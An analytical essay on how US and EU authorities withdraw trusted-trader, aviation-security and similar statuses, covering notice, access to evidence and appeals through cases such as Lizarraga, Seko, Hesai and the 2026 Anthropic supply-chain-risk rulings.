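Regulated agents and known consignors come under a separate law, Commission Implementing Regulation 2015/1998. If a national aviation authority is no longer satisfied that a firm meets the security requirements, it must withdraw the firm's status for the site concerned. It must then ensure within 24 hours that the EU database on supply chain security shows the change. Airlines and other agents use the database to check whether they can accept cargo as secure, so the change cuts the firm off from customers across the EU.

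The regulation is much more precise about that entry than about the firm's right to reply, for which it sets no standard period. How much warning the firm gets depends mainly on national administrative law. The principle in *Sopropé* is general and should apply to aviation authorities too, but it does not specify a number of days. Two forwarders with the same fault in different countries could therefore get quite different treatment.

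### A forwarder that passed unscreened cargo

Suppose a freight forwarder works on both sides of the Atlantic and holds all four kinds of status. On day 0, inspectors find that it has handed unscreened cargo to airlines as screened. For simplicity, assume that each authority can act on the finding, writes its letter the same day and delivers it by hand, and that the firm takes the full time allowed for its reply. Real cases would take longer because officials need time to assemble the evidence.

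| Procedure | The firm learns the grounds | The firm can respond | The status ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSA, ordinary | Day 0 | Until day 15 | Day 15 at the earliest, with no latest date |
| TSA, emergency | Day 0, in a brief statement | Only afterwards, by petition | Day 0 |
| CTPAT | No fixed day | On appeal; the 2009 notice promises nothing earlier | Benefits can stop on day 0; removal can be immediate in aggravated cases |
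| AEO, ordinary | Day 0 | Until day 30 | Suspension from day 30 to day 60 or 90, then possible revocation |
| AEO, immediate | Day 0, with the decision | After the suspension begins and before any revocation | Suspension from day 0 |
| EU regulated agent | Depends on national law | Depends on national law | When the withdrawal takes effect; the database shows it within 24 hours |

AEO status lasts longest under the ordinary procedures, but this isn't necessarily lax, since customs officers can start opening more of the forwarder's consignments on day 1 without changing its status. During the 15 days of TSA's ordinary procedure, cargo screened by the operator is doubtful unless somebody else screens it again. Some sites with VEU status have had as much as 120 days' notice, but nobody had accused them of a lapse.

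The right procedure also depends on why the cargo went unscreened. Perhaps a scanner broke down one evening and a supervisor let a dozen consignments through, but the firm then reported the lapse itself, traced the goods and repaired the machine. The lapse was serious, but the danger is over, and it would be hard to argue that TSA had to close the business that day. A month to show that it won't happen again, as an AEO would get, seems about right.

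Alternatively, staff may have spent months recording scans they never made, with their manager's knowledge. Every consignment the firm calls secure would then be suspect, and so would anything it says in its defence. A notice would also give the manager two weeks to alter the records. TSA would have good reason to use its emergency power, and EU customs could rely on the exception for threats and probably the one for fraud.

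Inspectors who find unscreened boxes may not know on day 0 which of these has happened. EU customs law lets an authority suspend an AEO when it has grounds for revocation but lacks part of the evidence, and the suspension can be immediate if the threat is serious enough. TSA's rule allows only full withdrawal, either after notice or immediately. An official who is unsure must therefore let the firm carry on for at least two weeks or withdraw its whole approval at once, and neither is a good response to uncertainty.

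### Acting first and hearing later

An authority that acts at once does so because wrongly leaving an operator open can do more harm than wrongly closing it. A forwarder that TSA wrongly closes for two weeks loses revenue and perhaps some customers, whereas wrongly leaving it open may lead to an explosion and deaths, which can't be reversed. This argument is much weaker for customs benefits.

The usual complaint is that the authorities can call almost anything an emergency, and the wording of the rules largely supports it. TSA must find an emergency, but its regulation doesn't define one. CBP can rely on national security or "inadequate security". The EU's exception is not much narrower, since it covers threats to the environment and consumers, and the word "restrictively" appears only in guidance. The exception in the general US statute on licences is equally open-ended.

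A closed list of emergencies would work poorly, because someone who wants to put a bomb on an aircraft will look for a method the regulators did not think of. TSA should not have to amend its regulations before it can respond. It could instead require the official to state in writing what harm might occur during the 15-day reply period and why only withdrawal would prevent it. An official with good grounds for acting could write this statement in an hour. The official could justify withdrawal for the forwarder with the false records but not for the one with the broken scanner, which would stay open.

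The duration of the measure probably matters more than the definition. An immediate AEO suspension is meant to be temporary, and the firm should be heard before customs revokes its status. If officials have misjudged the urgency, they will have to reconsider the question within weeks. After a TSA emergency withdrawal, the firm must get the decision reversed itself. TSA could keep its power to act the same day but have the measure lapse after, say, 30 days unless it had served an ordinary notice by then. A dangerous firm could regain its approval if TSA missed the deadline, but meeting it would be up to the agency, and a month is ample time to write up a case that was strong enough to close a business.

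The slow ordinary procedure makes this worse. The rule gives officials no middle course when 15 days seems too long to wait but the case falls short of an emergency, so they must be somewhat tempted to stretch the word "emergency". A shorter reply period for urgent cases, perhaps three days, would remove much of that temptation. The EU already uses a 24-hour period for decisions about goods not declared to customs, so very short hearings are possible, although a firm needs longer to answer a charge about its whole security system.

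TSA's rule does not require the agency to count or publish its emergency withdrawals, so outsiders cannot easily tell how often it uses or abuses this power. For CTPAT, GAO's audit points to CBP acting too slowly or not at all. In one case, CBP took two years to suspend an air carrier. Loose definitions are a weakness, but on this evidence, reform of CTPAT would start with the cases where CBP did nothing.

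The Canadian haulier that learned of its nine-day suspension from its own customers had a different complaint: CBP had not told it. Security does not ordinarily justify this failure, because an authority can tell the firm at the moment it acts without losing any time. The exception is when a warning would spoil an investigation. TSA's emergency rule guarantees that the firm is told, because the withdrawal has no effect until the firm receives it. CBP's 2009 notice contains no similar rule.

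## Whether a firm has a right to its status and to see the evidence

CBP treated the Canadian haulier badly, but whether it broke the law depends on the legal standing of trusted status. An authority can probably withdraw the status without explanation if it is a favour, but owes the firm at least notice and a chance to answer if the law protects it.

### A favour or a protected interest

CTPAT is voluntary, and a firm that CBP removes loses an advantage over its competitors but can still import on the same terms as any other importer. The status also depends on officials' confidence in the firm, which they can lose for good reasons that they could not prove at a hearing. If every withdrawal required something like a trial, officials would presumably admit fewer firms and be slower to remove the bad ones.

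But the firm has paid for fences, guards and training because the authority published criteria and promised benefits to firms that met them. Its customers may have chosen it because of its status. An official who can revoke that status without giving reasons could do so to punish a firm for complaining, or for something unrelated to security.

American courts no longer deny a benefit constitutional protection simply by calling it a privilege. The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids the federal government to take away liberty or property without "due process of law", and the Supreme Court has read "property" broadly. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), it held that officials must hold a hearing before they stop a person's welfare payments. In *Board of Regents v. Roth* (1972), it limited protection to holders with a legitimate claim of entitlement to the benefit, not just a hope of keeping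 it. A holder usually has such a claim if the agency may withdraw the benefit only for stated reasons, but usually not if the agency may withdraw it at will.

CTPAT is a hard case by that standard. The statute links denying benefits to a failure of security and provides members with "appropriate protections", which suggests that a firm keeps its benefits while it complies. But the national-security exception leaves CBP so much discretion that a court could easily decide that a compliant firm has no right to keep them.

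A firm can also argue from its reputation, under a doctrine called "stigma-plus". Judge Garcia (2026) explained in *Hesai Technology Co., Ltd v. United States Department of Defense* that a firm has a protected liberty interest if the government damages its reputation and also takes away a legal right, or if the stigma is so severe that it broadly shuts the firm out of its trade. Hesai, a Chinese maker of laser sensors for vehicles, was on the Pentagon's public list of "Chinese military companies", which bars firms from certain federal contracts, grants and loans. The court held that losing the right to be considered for contracts like everyone else was enough, and that Hesai did not have to name a contract it wanted.

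A suspended CTPAT member would struggle to meet this test, because it then faces the same ordinary inspection as everyone else. A screening business that loses TSA's approval has a much better argument, because it is no longer allowed to do the work at all.

### The three-factor test

Once a court finds a protected interest, it has to decide how much procedure the firm should get. It uses the test from *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), in which a man challenged the government's decision to stop his disability benefits without an oral hearing. The Supreme Court ruled against him, partly because such decisions depend largely on medical reports and he could have a full hearing afterwards. Courts weigh three factors:

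- the private interest that the government's action affects;
- the risk of a mistake under the existing procedure, and how far more safeguards would reduce it;
- the government's interest, including the burden that more procedure would impose.

The test assigns no weights, so two judges can apply it to the same facts and disagree. The second factor probably helps a CTPAT member most. GAO found that CBP staff may log several firms for one seizure before deciding which was culpable. A letter asking each firm what happened would catch some of the mistakes this causes and would burden CBP very little. It is much harder to argue that an importer needs witnesses and cross-examination before CBP opens more of its containers.

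### Section 558(c) and the meaning of "licence"

A firm may not need to rely on the Constitution to get notice, because the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how US federal agencies make decisions, already gives licence holders that right. Section 558(c) entitles them to written notice of the facts or conduct that may justify action against the licence, and to an opportunity "to demonstrate or achieve compliance with all lawful requirements."

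The word "achieve" matters because it means a firm that admits its fence was broken can mend the fence and keep its licence. The exception for wilful violations makes sense, since it denies this second chance to firms that broke the rules deliberately. The exception for public health, interest or safety is much vaguer.

The Act's definition of a licence includes an agency's certificates, approvals, registrations and memberships. TSA's approval of a security programme easily fits that definition. A court could decide either way on CTPAT status. CTPAT calls its participants members, which favours treating the status as a licence, but the definition ends with "other form of permission", and nobody needs permission from CTPAT to import goods. A site with VEU status cannot rely on section 558(c), because Congress exempted export-control decisions from this part of the Act.

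### The broker in San Diego

A missing notice caused problems for CBP when it tried to suspend the filing code of Guillermo Lizarraga, a customs broker in San Diego. Judge Eaton (2010) set out the facts in *Lizarraga Customs Broker v. Bureau of Customs and Border Protection*.

On 21 October 2008, the director of field operations at the Otay Mesa border crossing asked headquarters to deactivate Lizarraga's code for misuse. After an internal review, an assistant commissioner decided on 3 November to suspend it "indefinitely and immediately". CBP alleged that Lizarraga was using the code to facilitate narcotics smuggling and was letting non-employees use his licence and code. It did not tell him about the review or ask for his side. Its letter reached him on 11 November and gave him three days before the suspension began.

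CBP told Lizarraga that he could stay in business by filing on paper. He replied that this was virtually impossible. Brokers and importers filed 96 percent of entries electronically. A broker with a code had ten working days after the release of the goods to submit estimated duties, but without a code Lizarraga would have to submit them before CBP released the goods. Most of his clients imported fresh produce, which also needed food-safety paperwork, and at weekends CBP would give him only two hours to present it. A national brokers' association told the court that staff who could key in paper entries typically worked from 8 a.m. to 4 p.m., while electronic filers could get goods released almost around the clock. The association was defending its members, but its argument is convincing for fresh produce.

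Lizarraga asked the Court of International Trade, which hears customs disputes, to block the suspension. On 14 November, the day the suspension was due to begin, the court heard both sides and ordered a halt to it. CBP then agreed not to suspend the code before the court ruled on a longer injunction.

The court never issued that ruling. In March 2010, it ordered further fact-finding on how badly losing the code would hurt the business. If losing the code amounted to losing his broker's licence, Lizarraga would have a much stronger constitutional claim. Four weeks later, the government conceded by filing a "confession of judgment". It promised not to suspend or deactivate the code for anything that had happened before the final order, and admitted that any such suspension must comply with section 558.

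Lizarraga wanted the court to declare CBP's conduct unlawful as well, but Judge Eaton held in October 2010 that the promise left nothing to decide. The case is weaker as a precedent than it first appears, because the court did not rule that a filing code is a protected interest and left open whether the procedure in section 558 would be enough in a future case.

The practical result was still bad for CBP. Its promise covered the alleged smuggling and anything else in the almost two years since. The court never tested the allegations, so CBP had either nearly ruined a man over false ones or lost the use of this sanction against someone it rightly believed was helping drug smugglers. The government may have had other reasons to give up, such as weak evidence, but the fault it conceded was the lack of procedure.

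CBP also had time to give Lizarraga notice and a chance to reply before the suspension. It was due to begin 24 days after the field director's request and 11 days after the decision to act "immediately". If CBP had written to Lizarraga on 21 October and allowed ten days for a reply, it could have kept to the same schedule.

### The time limits that CBP proposed

In February 2013, CBP cited the case when it proposed rules for three "license-like" privileges: filing codes, the immediate delivery of goods such as fresh produce before formal entry, and the right to file from a distant location. It reasoned that all three resemble licences because a firm has to meet eligibility requirements to get them. CTPAT has eligibility requirements too, so the same reasoning should apply, but the proposal did not cover CTPAT.

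The regulation on filing codes in force on 13 July 2026, in eCFR's *Part 142—Entry Process* (2026), has none of the proposed safeguards. Its one sentence on withdrawal lets an assistant commissioner or a delegate refuse the use of a code that a broker or importer has misused. CBP relied on the same provision against Lizarraga.

| | Proposed ordinary route | Proposed immediate route | Regulation in July 2026 |
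|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | In writing, with the facts | In writing, with the facts, when the suspension starts | None specified |
| Time to appeal | 10 calendar days | 10 calendar days | None specified |
| CBP's decision | Within 30 working days of the appeal | Within 15 working days of the appeal | No deadline |
| Use of the code during the appeal | Continues | Stops | Not specified |

Under the proposed ordinary route, Lizarraga would have had until 21 November 2008 to reply and received a decision by early January. Under the immediate route, which CBP could have used for wilful misuse or a danger to the public, he would have lost the code at once and received a decision by mid-December. Either route would have been better than two years of litigation that did not settle any question about the smuggling.

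The proposal gave the broker ten days to dispute the charge but set aside no time to correct the fault, although section 558(c) requires a chance to "achieve compliance". The administrative burden of the procedure is unlikely to have been an obstacle, since CBP estimated that it used each of these powers fewer than ten times a year.

CBP must follow section 558(c) even where its regulations are silent. But the regulation doesn't specify how long a broker has to answer or when CBP must decide. Other brokers, such as Seko and American Customs Brokers, have since filed their own suits against the agency.

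### Why the argument hardly arises in the EU

In EU customs law, the right to be heard applies to adverse customs decisions in general. A firm therefore only needs to show that a decision about its AEO status is a customs decision, and does not first have to prove that it has a property or liberty interest.

Gellert (2009), in *Withdrawal, revocation and suspension of AEO certification*, worked through that step under an earlier customs code. Granting AEO status met the code's definition of a customs decision because it is an official act under customs rules that settles an individual case and has legal effects for a named firm. Gellert regarded it as clearly a favourable decision, and withdrawing a favourable decision is plainly adverse. The privilege argument is therefore weak for AEO status, even though joining the programme is as voluntary as joining CTPAT.

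*Sopropé*, the 2008 judgment behind the modern rule, concerned a Portuguese shoe importer that had eight days to comment before customs demanded unpaid duties. The customs code of the time did not provide for a prior hearing, but the European Court of Justice held that national authorities must still respect the right to be heard when they apply EU law. It accepted a period of eight to 15 days in principle and left the national court to check whether the importer had had enough time. The 30 days that an AEO now gets are therefore more than the principle requires.

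The right also covers the evidence. According to Vismara's *The Right to be Heard in EU Customs Law*, the authority's letter must identify the documents and information it intends to rely on and tell the firm that it has a right to see them. The reasons for the final decision must also correspond to those in the letter, so customs cannot ask a firm about its site security and then revoke its status over its tax record.

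If an authority breaches a firm's right to be heard, the European Court of Justice treats the decision as defective only if hearing the firm might have changed the outcome. Vismara warns against applying this test too strictly, because a firm would then have to win on the merits to prove that it should have had a hearing, and the right would lose any independent value.

### Evidence that the firm may not see

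A firm can do little with a chance to reply if it does not know the evidence against it. But authorities often withdraw status because of information they want to protect, such as a tip from an informant or their rules for selecting cargo for inspection.

The leading American case is *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014). Ralls, a US company with Chinese owners, had bought four wind-farm companies near a Navy training area in Oregon. President Obama ordered it to sell them after a review by CFIUS, the government committee that examines foreign investments for security risks. Ralls had been able to argue its case to the committee, but officials had not shown it their evidence. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, held that due process entitled Ralls to notice of the action, access to the unclassified evidence behind it and a chance to rebut that evidence. The government could withhold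 the classified evidence.

The court applied the same rule to Hesai in August 2026. The Pentagon had listed the company in January 2024, and Hesai sued. In October 2024, the Pentagon cancelled that listing and immediately relisted Hesai, with additional grounds and evidence. Hesai saw the record only after the decision was final.

The government argued that a warning would let companies hide their ties to foreign governments, for example by moving assets into new entities. Judge Garcia answered that an agency may delay the hearing only if it gives a "particularized" reason why earlier notice would do harm. Hesai was a publicly traded company that already knew the Pentagon was watching it, so it was hard to see what another warning would add. The judge contrasted this with the seizure of a yacht, which its owner could have sailed away or hidden.

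By this standard, the forwarder with the false screening records resembles the yacht, and the one with the broken scanner does not.

Hesai won on procedure but stayed on the list. The court refused to assume that a reply from the company would have made no difference, but it sent the case back without cancelling the designation because of the security interests involved. The Pentagon had already listed Hesai again in June 2026, this time with published reasons. Lizarraga kept his code because the government gave up the case. An agency that defends a national-security decision to the end may lose on procedure and still keep the sanction in place while it corrects the error.

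#### Replies in writing

A firm's right to see the evidence does not include a right to question witnesses. In 2021, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) revoked the authority of China Telecom's American subsidiary to provide telephone services in the United States. The FCC decided the case on written submissions, and the company argued that it should have had a hearing before an administrative law judge. In *China Telecom v. FCC* (2022), the D.C. Circuit applied the *Mathews* test and held that the written procedure was enough.

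That is reassuring for TSA, whose ordinary procedure is also in writing. But the FCC's main concern was what a company controlled by the Chinese state might do in future, and lawyers can argue about that on paper. If TSA's case depends on whether a manager ordered staff to forge records, somebody is probably lying, and it would help to question the witnesses in person. The forwarder would then have a better claim to an oral hearing than China Telecom had.

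#### Information that is sensitive but not classified

The distinction in *Ralls* between classified and unclassified evidence is awkward for aviation because TSA protects a large category of unclassified information, called sensitive security information, that could harm transport security if it became public. This category includes security programmes, inspection details and assessments of weaknesses.

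TSA's regulations allow the agency to share such information with a firm that needs it to answer an enforcement case, but don't require it to, and TSA can insist on a background check first. A forwarder will already know its own security programme, so the difficulty is mostly with other material, such as a threat report or the method behind an undercover test. If TSA withheld that material, the forwarder could cite *Ralls*, because the evidence is unclassified. TSA would reply that Congress told it to protect the information.

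A good summary of the evidence would avoid most of these disputes. A firm can usually answer an allegation if it knows which consignments and dates are in question and what its staff allegedly did. It rarely needs the informant's name. A summary helps much less when the informant's honesty is the issue.

### Two rulings on Anthropic

In 2026, two courts reached opposite conclusions on notice in cases brought by Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models. The Pentagon had vetted Anthropic thoroughly as a supplier, and the company had received a Top Secret facility clearance after an 18-month review. It then refused to drop contract terms that prohibited the use of Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and the mass surveillance of Americans. On 27 February, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth publicly ordered his department to designate the company a "supply-chain risk". The department did so in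 early March under two different statutes, and Anthropic challenged each designation in a different court.

*Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), a 27 August ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, concerned Anthropic's designation under a military procurement law. Judge Rita Lin found that the government had violated the company's rights to due process and free speech. Anthropic had known that the department disliked its contract terms, but it learned the factual basis for the designation only during the lawsuit.

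The ruling illustrates the second *Mathews* factor. The department made its case in a four-page memo, warning mainly that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. The government stopped relying on that warning after undisputed evidence showed that the company cannot reach its models once the department has deployed them. Anthropic could have corrected the mistake by letter if asked. The judge also found no urgency that justified acting before Anthropic could respond, and secrecy was not a convincing excuse because the government had filed its entire record on the public docket.

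The other designation was made under a 2018 law on supply-chain security in federal purchasing. That law requires notice and a chance to respond before the decision, but an agency head may delay both if an urgent national-security interest requires immediate action. In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), decided on 25 September, the D.C. Circuit upheld the exclusion over one judge's dissent. The majority found ample support for the department's view of the risk, partly because restrictions built into Claude had stopped it from performing tasks for government users. It rejected the due-process claim because the department had promptly told the company of the exclusion and the reasons for it, then given it a fair opportunity to contest them. Anthropic (2026) said in its brief that it received the notice on 4 March but the determination itself only on 19 March.

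The D.C. Circuit therefore decided that prompt notice afterwards was enough in that case. This is hard to reconcile with its ruling for Hesai five weeks earlier. Urgency may explain the difference. When the court refused in April to pause the exclusion, it stressed the active military conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The Pentagon had no comparable emergency when it relisted Hesai.

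Neither Anthropic ruling is necessarily final. On 13 October, the company asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear its case, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse still listed the case as ongoing in mid-November. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal the California ruling.

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California also said that an agency can follow its own statute and still violate the Constitution. TSA's emergency rule and CTPAT's national-security exception would therefore not by themselves defeat a trusted firm's due-process claim. But the judge accepted that the government can often designate a firm without notice, because many targets are foreign and have no due-process rights. Hesai's case, which it brought with its subsidiary, shows that having a foreign parent company does not always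 rule out a claim. But a foreign manufacturer in CTPAT with no presence in the United States, or a foreign customer of an American cloud company, may have only the protections in the programme's own rules.

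## Appeals to the agency and review by courts

Lizarraga and Hesai took their cases to court, but a firm that has lost its status will usually appeal to the agency first, which costs less. Some agencies must decide within weeks, while others have six months. In most programmes, the firm goes without its status while it waits.

### CTPAT appeals

Under the U.S. Code's *Title 6—Domestic Security*, a CTPAT member has 90 days from CBP's decision to appeal to the Secretary of Homeland Security, who then has 180 days to decide. A firm that uses its full 90 days could wait about nine months from CBP's decision for an answer. A firm that has lost only some of its benefits can also appeal.

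If CBP acted on the ground that the firm knowingly gave false information during validation, the firm has only 30 days to appeal, a third of the usual time. The Secretary still has 180 days to decide.

The statute does not give the firm a hearing, say whether it keeps its benefits during the appeal, or set a penalty if the Secretary misses the deadline. The deadlines are much shorter when CBP acts against the operator of an examination station. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Appeal to the Assistant Commissioner; procedure; status of CES operations* (1996), the operator has ten calendar days to appeal, and CBP normally has 30 working days to send a written decision with reasons. The operator has more to lose than most CTPAT members, which may justify the shorter deadlines, but the rule also suggests that CBP can review a security case in about six weeks.

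### TSA: reconsideration, then a court of appeals

TSA's deadlines are shorter still. Under the withdrawal rule in the eCFR, a firm has 15 calendar days after it receives the withdrawal to petition for reconsideration. It sends the petition to the official who made the decision, who passes it to the head of TSA. The head then has 15 days from receiving it to affirm the withdrawal or order the official to rescind it. The rule sets no deadline for passing the petition on, but a firm that petitions at once could have an answer in a little over two weeks.

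Meanwhile, the firm cannot work under the programme. It may ask for a stay, but the request goes to the same official. To grant a stay after an emergency withdrawal, that official would have to agree that the firm can safely reopen, only days after finding that it had to close immediately. The forwarder with the broken scanner might get a stay by showing that the machine works again, but the one with the false records almost certainly would not.

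If the head of TSA affirms the withdrawal, the firm can go to a federal court of appeals. The U.S. Code's *Judicial review* section gives the firm 60 days from the final order to file, in Washington, D.C., or in the circuit where it has its main office. The court can cancel or change the order, send the case back to TSA, or stay the order for good cause while it considers the case.

The court has much less power over the facts. It must accept TSA's findings if "substantial evidence" supports them, meaning enough evidence for a reasonable person to reach the same conclusion, even if the judges would have reached a different one. It can refuse to consider an objection the firm did not raise with TSA, unless the firm had a good reason for leaving it out. A firm therefore needs to make its whole case in its early letters to TSA, and it has about two weeks to write each one.

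If TSA officials have decided on written evidence alone whether a manager ordered staff to forge records, the court will probably not reopen the question. Judicial review is more useful to a firm that thinks TSA misread its own rules or ignored an important document.

### AEO appeals

An AEO appeals in the member state whose authority made the decision. EU law provides for at least two stages of appeal. The first is before the customs authority, a court or another designated body, and the second is before a higher independent body. The procedure must allow "prompt" correction of mistakes, but national law sets the time limits.

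Under Article 45 of the European Union's customs code, *Regulation (EU) No 952/2013 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2013), an appeal does not by itself stop a decision from taking effect. But the customs authorities must suspend all or part of the decision either if they have good reason to believe that it breaks customs law or if the firm may suffer irreparable damage.

This is more generous than the American rules because the authority must grant a stay when the conditions are met, whereas TSA's rule only lets the firm ask for one. But an authority that has just suspended a firm will rarely concede that it broke the law. Irreparable damage is probably the better argument for a firm whose largest customer insists on AEO status, though a firm that only faces more inspections would find such damage hard to show.

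A first suspension of AEO status lasts only 30 days, so it could easily end before the appeal does. The month that an AEO normally gets to respond before suspension is therefore likely to help it more than the appeal.

### Seko's suspension, day by day

Seko Customs Brokerage, an Illinois company that clears parcels for online retailers, lost two kinds of trusted treatment in May 2024. One was CTPAT. The other was the Entry Type 86 test, a CBP pilot scheme with a streamlined procedure for duty-free parcels worth less than $800. The U.S. Court of International Trade's *Seko Customs Brokerage, Inc. v. United States* (2024) records what followed:

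- **17 May:** CBP suspended Seko from CTPAT for 90 days. Its letter cited inconsistencies between Seko's Type 86 filings and the cargo manifests.
- **20 May:** CBP suspended Seko from the Type 86 test, also for 90 days.
- **23 May:** Seko asked CBP to reconsider.
- **31 May:** CBP reinstated Seko in both programmes for 90 days, on conditions. Seko had 30 days to draw up and carry out a plan showing that its filings would be accurate.
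- **1 June:** Seko sued.
- **11 June:** CBP gave Seko the details. They included illicit goods that officers had seized, wrong or inadequate product descriptions, faulty signatures on powers of attorney, and recipients who had exceeded the daily limit on duty-free parcels.
- **25 June:** CBP rejected Seko's offer, made twice that month, to pause the lawsuit.
- **3 July:** CBP extended the deadline for the plan to 31 July.
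- **15 July:** Judge Claire Kelly refused to grant an injunction.

The court let Seko drop the case on 3 September, Trade Law Daily reported in *Seko Drops Suit Challenging Temporary Suspension From Type 86 Program*.

Seko got a detailed explanation 25 days after the first suspension and 11 days after CBP had reinstated it. When Seko asked CBP to reconsider, it had only a general description of the problem. CBP then told it to fix its filings before specifying the faults.

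The letter of 23 May still got a favorable answer from CBP in eight days, while the statute allows 180 days for an appeal. It isn't clear whether the letter persuaded officials that they had acted too harshly, or whether they had always meant the suspension as a brief warning. The statute doesn't guarantee such a quick review.

### Why the court refused to help

A court considering an injunction before trial weighs the firm's chance of winning, the harm to the firm, the balance of hardship between the two sides, and the public interest. The firm must show that it is likely to suffer irreparable harm without the injunction. Judge Kelly decided that Seko had not shown this, so the court did not need to consider the other factors.

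By then, most of Seko's original requests were moot, because it had received the facts behind the suspension, reasonable time to respond and confidentiality. It asked instead for unconditional reinstatement until CBP proved its case.

Seko argued that it had lost online retailers as customers and that the suspensions had damaged its reputation. But its written statements did not make clear when those customers left, or why. If they left because of the suspension, an order lifting the conditions might not bring them back. Seko could have called witnesses at a hearing on 12 July but called none. It had also offered to pause its own lawsuit, which Judge Kelly thought a firm in urgent danger would be unlikely to do.

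The most important part of the ruling for other firms is that a loss is not irreparable merely because the firm can never recover it. The US government is immune from claims for damages unless Congress has agreed to them, so a firm may be unable to get its money back even if it wins. Judge Kelly reasoned that if this alone made Seko's loss irreparable, a firm that had lost even one dollar would meet the test. She added that suspension from an advantageous list always hurts a broker, so the suspension alone could not be enough.

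That reasoning protects CBP from having to defend every suspension before a judge within days. But it also gives little weight to the most common harm from losing trusted status, the loss of customers to a competitor, unless the firm can document each lost customer, which a firm suspended for a week will struggle to do.

The timing also weakened Seko's case. An injunction can prevent only future harm, and CBP had ended the suspension after two weeks. Conditional reinstatement gave Seko most of what it needed to keep trading and removed the best reason for a court to intervene, even though CBP had not admitted a mistake.

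The court did not decide in its ruling whether CBP had treated Seko lawfully. The government also disputed the court's jurisdiction and had moved to dismiss the case, but Seko withdrew before the court ruled on either point, so it is still uncertain whether a suspended CTPAT member can bring this kind of suit.

### The broker that won in 1986

Seko relied on the U.S. Court of International Trade's *American Customs Brokers Co. v. United States Customs Service* (1986), in which a Los Angeles broker won the kind of injunction Seko wanted. The Customs Service, CBP's predecessor, had audited the broker and found wrong social security numbers on about a hundred entries for imported cars. On 28 March 1986, an inspector told the broker orally that it had lost its right to the immediate delivery of goods before formal entry. The loss was indefinite, and the broker could not use its clients' immediate-delivery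 rights either.

The broker sued about a month later. Judge Restani temporarily restored its privileges on 30 April and granted an injunction on 27 May, after finding that all four factors favored the broker.

The main difference between the two brokers was that Seko was back in both programmes on the day of the ruling, whereas American Customs Brokers would still have been shut out indefinitely without the court's orders. American Customs Brokers also had better evidence. It produced sworn statements and detailed testimony about the accounts and opportunities it had lost, and the government offered nothing to contradict them.

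The broker also had a good legal argument. The court treated the privilege as a licence, so section 558(c) normally required a written warning. The government claimed that the audit letter was that warning, but the letter did not accuse the broker of anything. The broker received the list of wrong numbers only the day before the oral argument.

The government also could not identify any danger in letting the broker continue. The cars needed changes to meet US safety and emissions standards, but officials could not point to one that had missed those changes because of a wrong number. If the broker's mistakes had let unsafe cars onto the road, the public interest might have outweighed the broker's losses, and the broker might have had no right to a warning.

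These cases suggest that a firm in this position should go to court while it is still suspended, with witnesses who can explain which customers left and why. Lizarraga did even better by going to court before his suspension began.

### When the suspension ends before the appeal

Seko's CTPAT suspension would have expired on 15 August if CBP had not changed it. If Seko's letter of 23 May had been a statutory appeal, the Secretary could have taken until 19 November to decide it. Seko could therefore have served the full suspension, returned to the programme and waited three more months to learn whether it should have been suspended.

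When a suspension ends before an appeal is decided, the first decision is effectively final. An appeal against a 90-day suspension is useful only if the Secretary decides in less than half the permitted time, and the Canadian haulier's nine-day suspension would have ended before most firms could have found a lawyer.

The appeal matters more for a removal or a long suspension. The air carrier in GAO's audit was out of CTPAT for about six months, so a prompt appeal might have produced a decision just before the carrier returned. Winning late may also help a firm by clearing its record, since CBP staff consider aggravating factors when they choose a sanction, and an earlier suspension could presumably count as one.

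Congress could fix most of this problem by requiring that challenges to a suspension be decided before half of the suspension period has passed. Until then, a CTPAT member's best protection is a chance to respond before CBP acts, which the law does not clearly guarantee.

### The FAA's faster model

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies US pilots, airlines and repair shops, and it can stop them from operating immediately. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a separate agency best known for investigating crashes, reviews the FAA's decisions quickly.

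In an ordinary case, under the NTSB rules in the eCFR, a pilot or firm has 20 days to appeal, and a timely appeal postpones the FAA's order until the NTSB has decided. The FAA has to prove its case. An emergency order takes effect immediately, and the holder must surrender the certificate, as NTSB's *How to file Emergency Appeals* explains. The holder can then challenge both the claim that there is an emergency and the charges themselves:

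1. The holder has two days to petition against the finding of an emergency. Congress set this limit, and the NTSB cannot extend it. The FAA has two days to reply.
2. An NTSB judge rules on the petition within five days, without a hearing. If the judge grants it, the holder gets the certificate's privileges back during the appeal.
3. The holder has ten days from the date of the order to appeal against the order itself. A petition against the emergency also counts as an appeal.
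4. The judge holds a hearing within 30 days of the appeal. Both sides can question witnesses, and the judge announces the decision at the end.
5. Either side has two days to appeal to the full Board. Under the U.S. Code (2020), the Board must finish the case within 60 days of the original appeal.

The fast timetable is also hard on the holder, which has only five days to answer the FAA's formal complaint. A holder that needs more time can usually waive the timetable, but it then stays grounded longer unless it has won the petition.

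| Decision | Time to appeal | Does the firm keep its status meanwhile? | Time to decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTPAT | 90 days, or 30 for false information | The statute is silent | 180 days |
| TSA withdrawal | 15 days | No, unless TSA grants a stay | 15 days once the head of TSA has the petition |
| AEO | National law | No, unless customs suspends its decision | National law; must be "prompt" |
| FAA, ordinary | 20 days | Yes | No fixed limit |
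| FAA, emergency | 10 days, or 2 to dispute the emergency | No, unless the judge finds no emergency | 5 days on the emergency; 60 days on the whole case |

### How often certificate holders win

Holders seem to win few disputes over whether an emergency exists. Congress created the petition for these disputes in 2000, and the NTSB asked for comments on the procedure ten years later. One supporter wrote that the NTSB had found the FAA's emergency action valid in the vast majority of cases, according to NTSB's *Rules of Practice in Air Safety Proceedings* (2012), though this is not an official count.

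The test the judge must apply favours the FAA. The judge assumes that the FAA's factual allegations are true and asks whether a stay would probably compromise safety. If the FAA alleges that an air taxi company flew unfit aircraft, the judge considers how dangerous that would be. Whether the aircraft were actually unfit is decided later, at the hearing.

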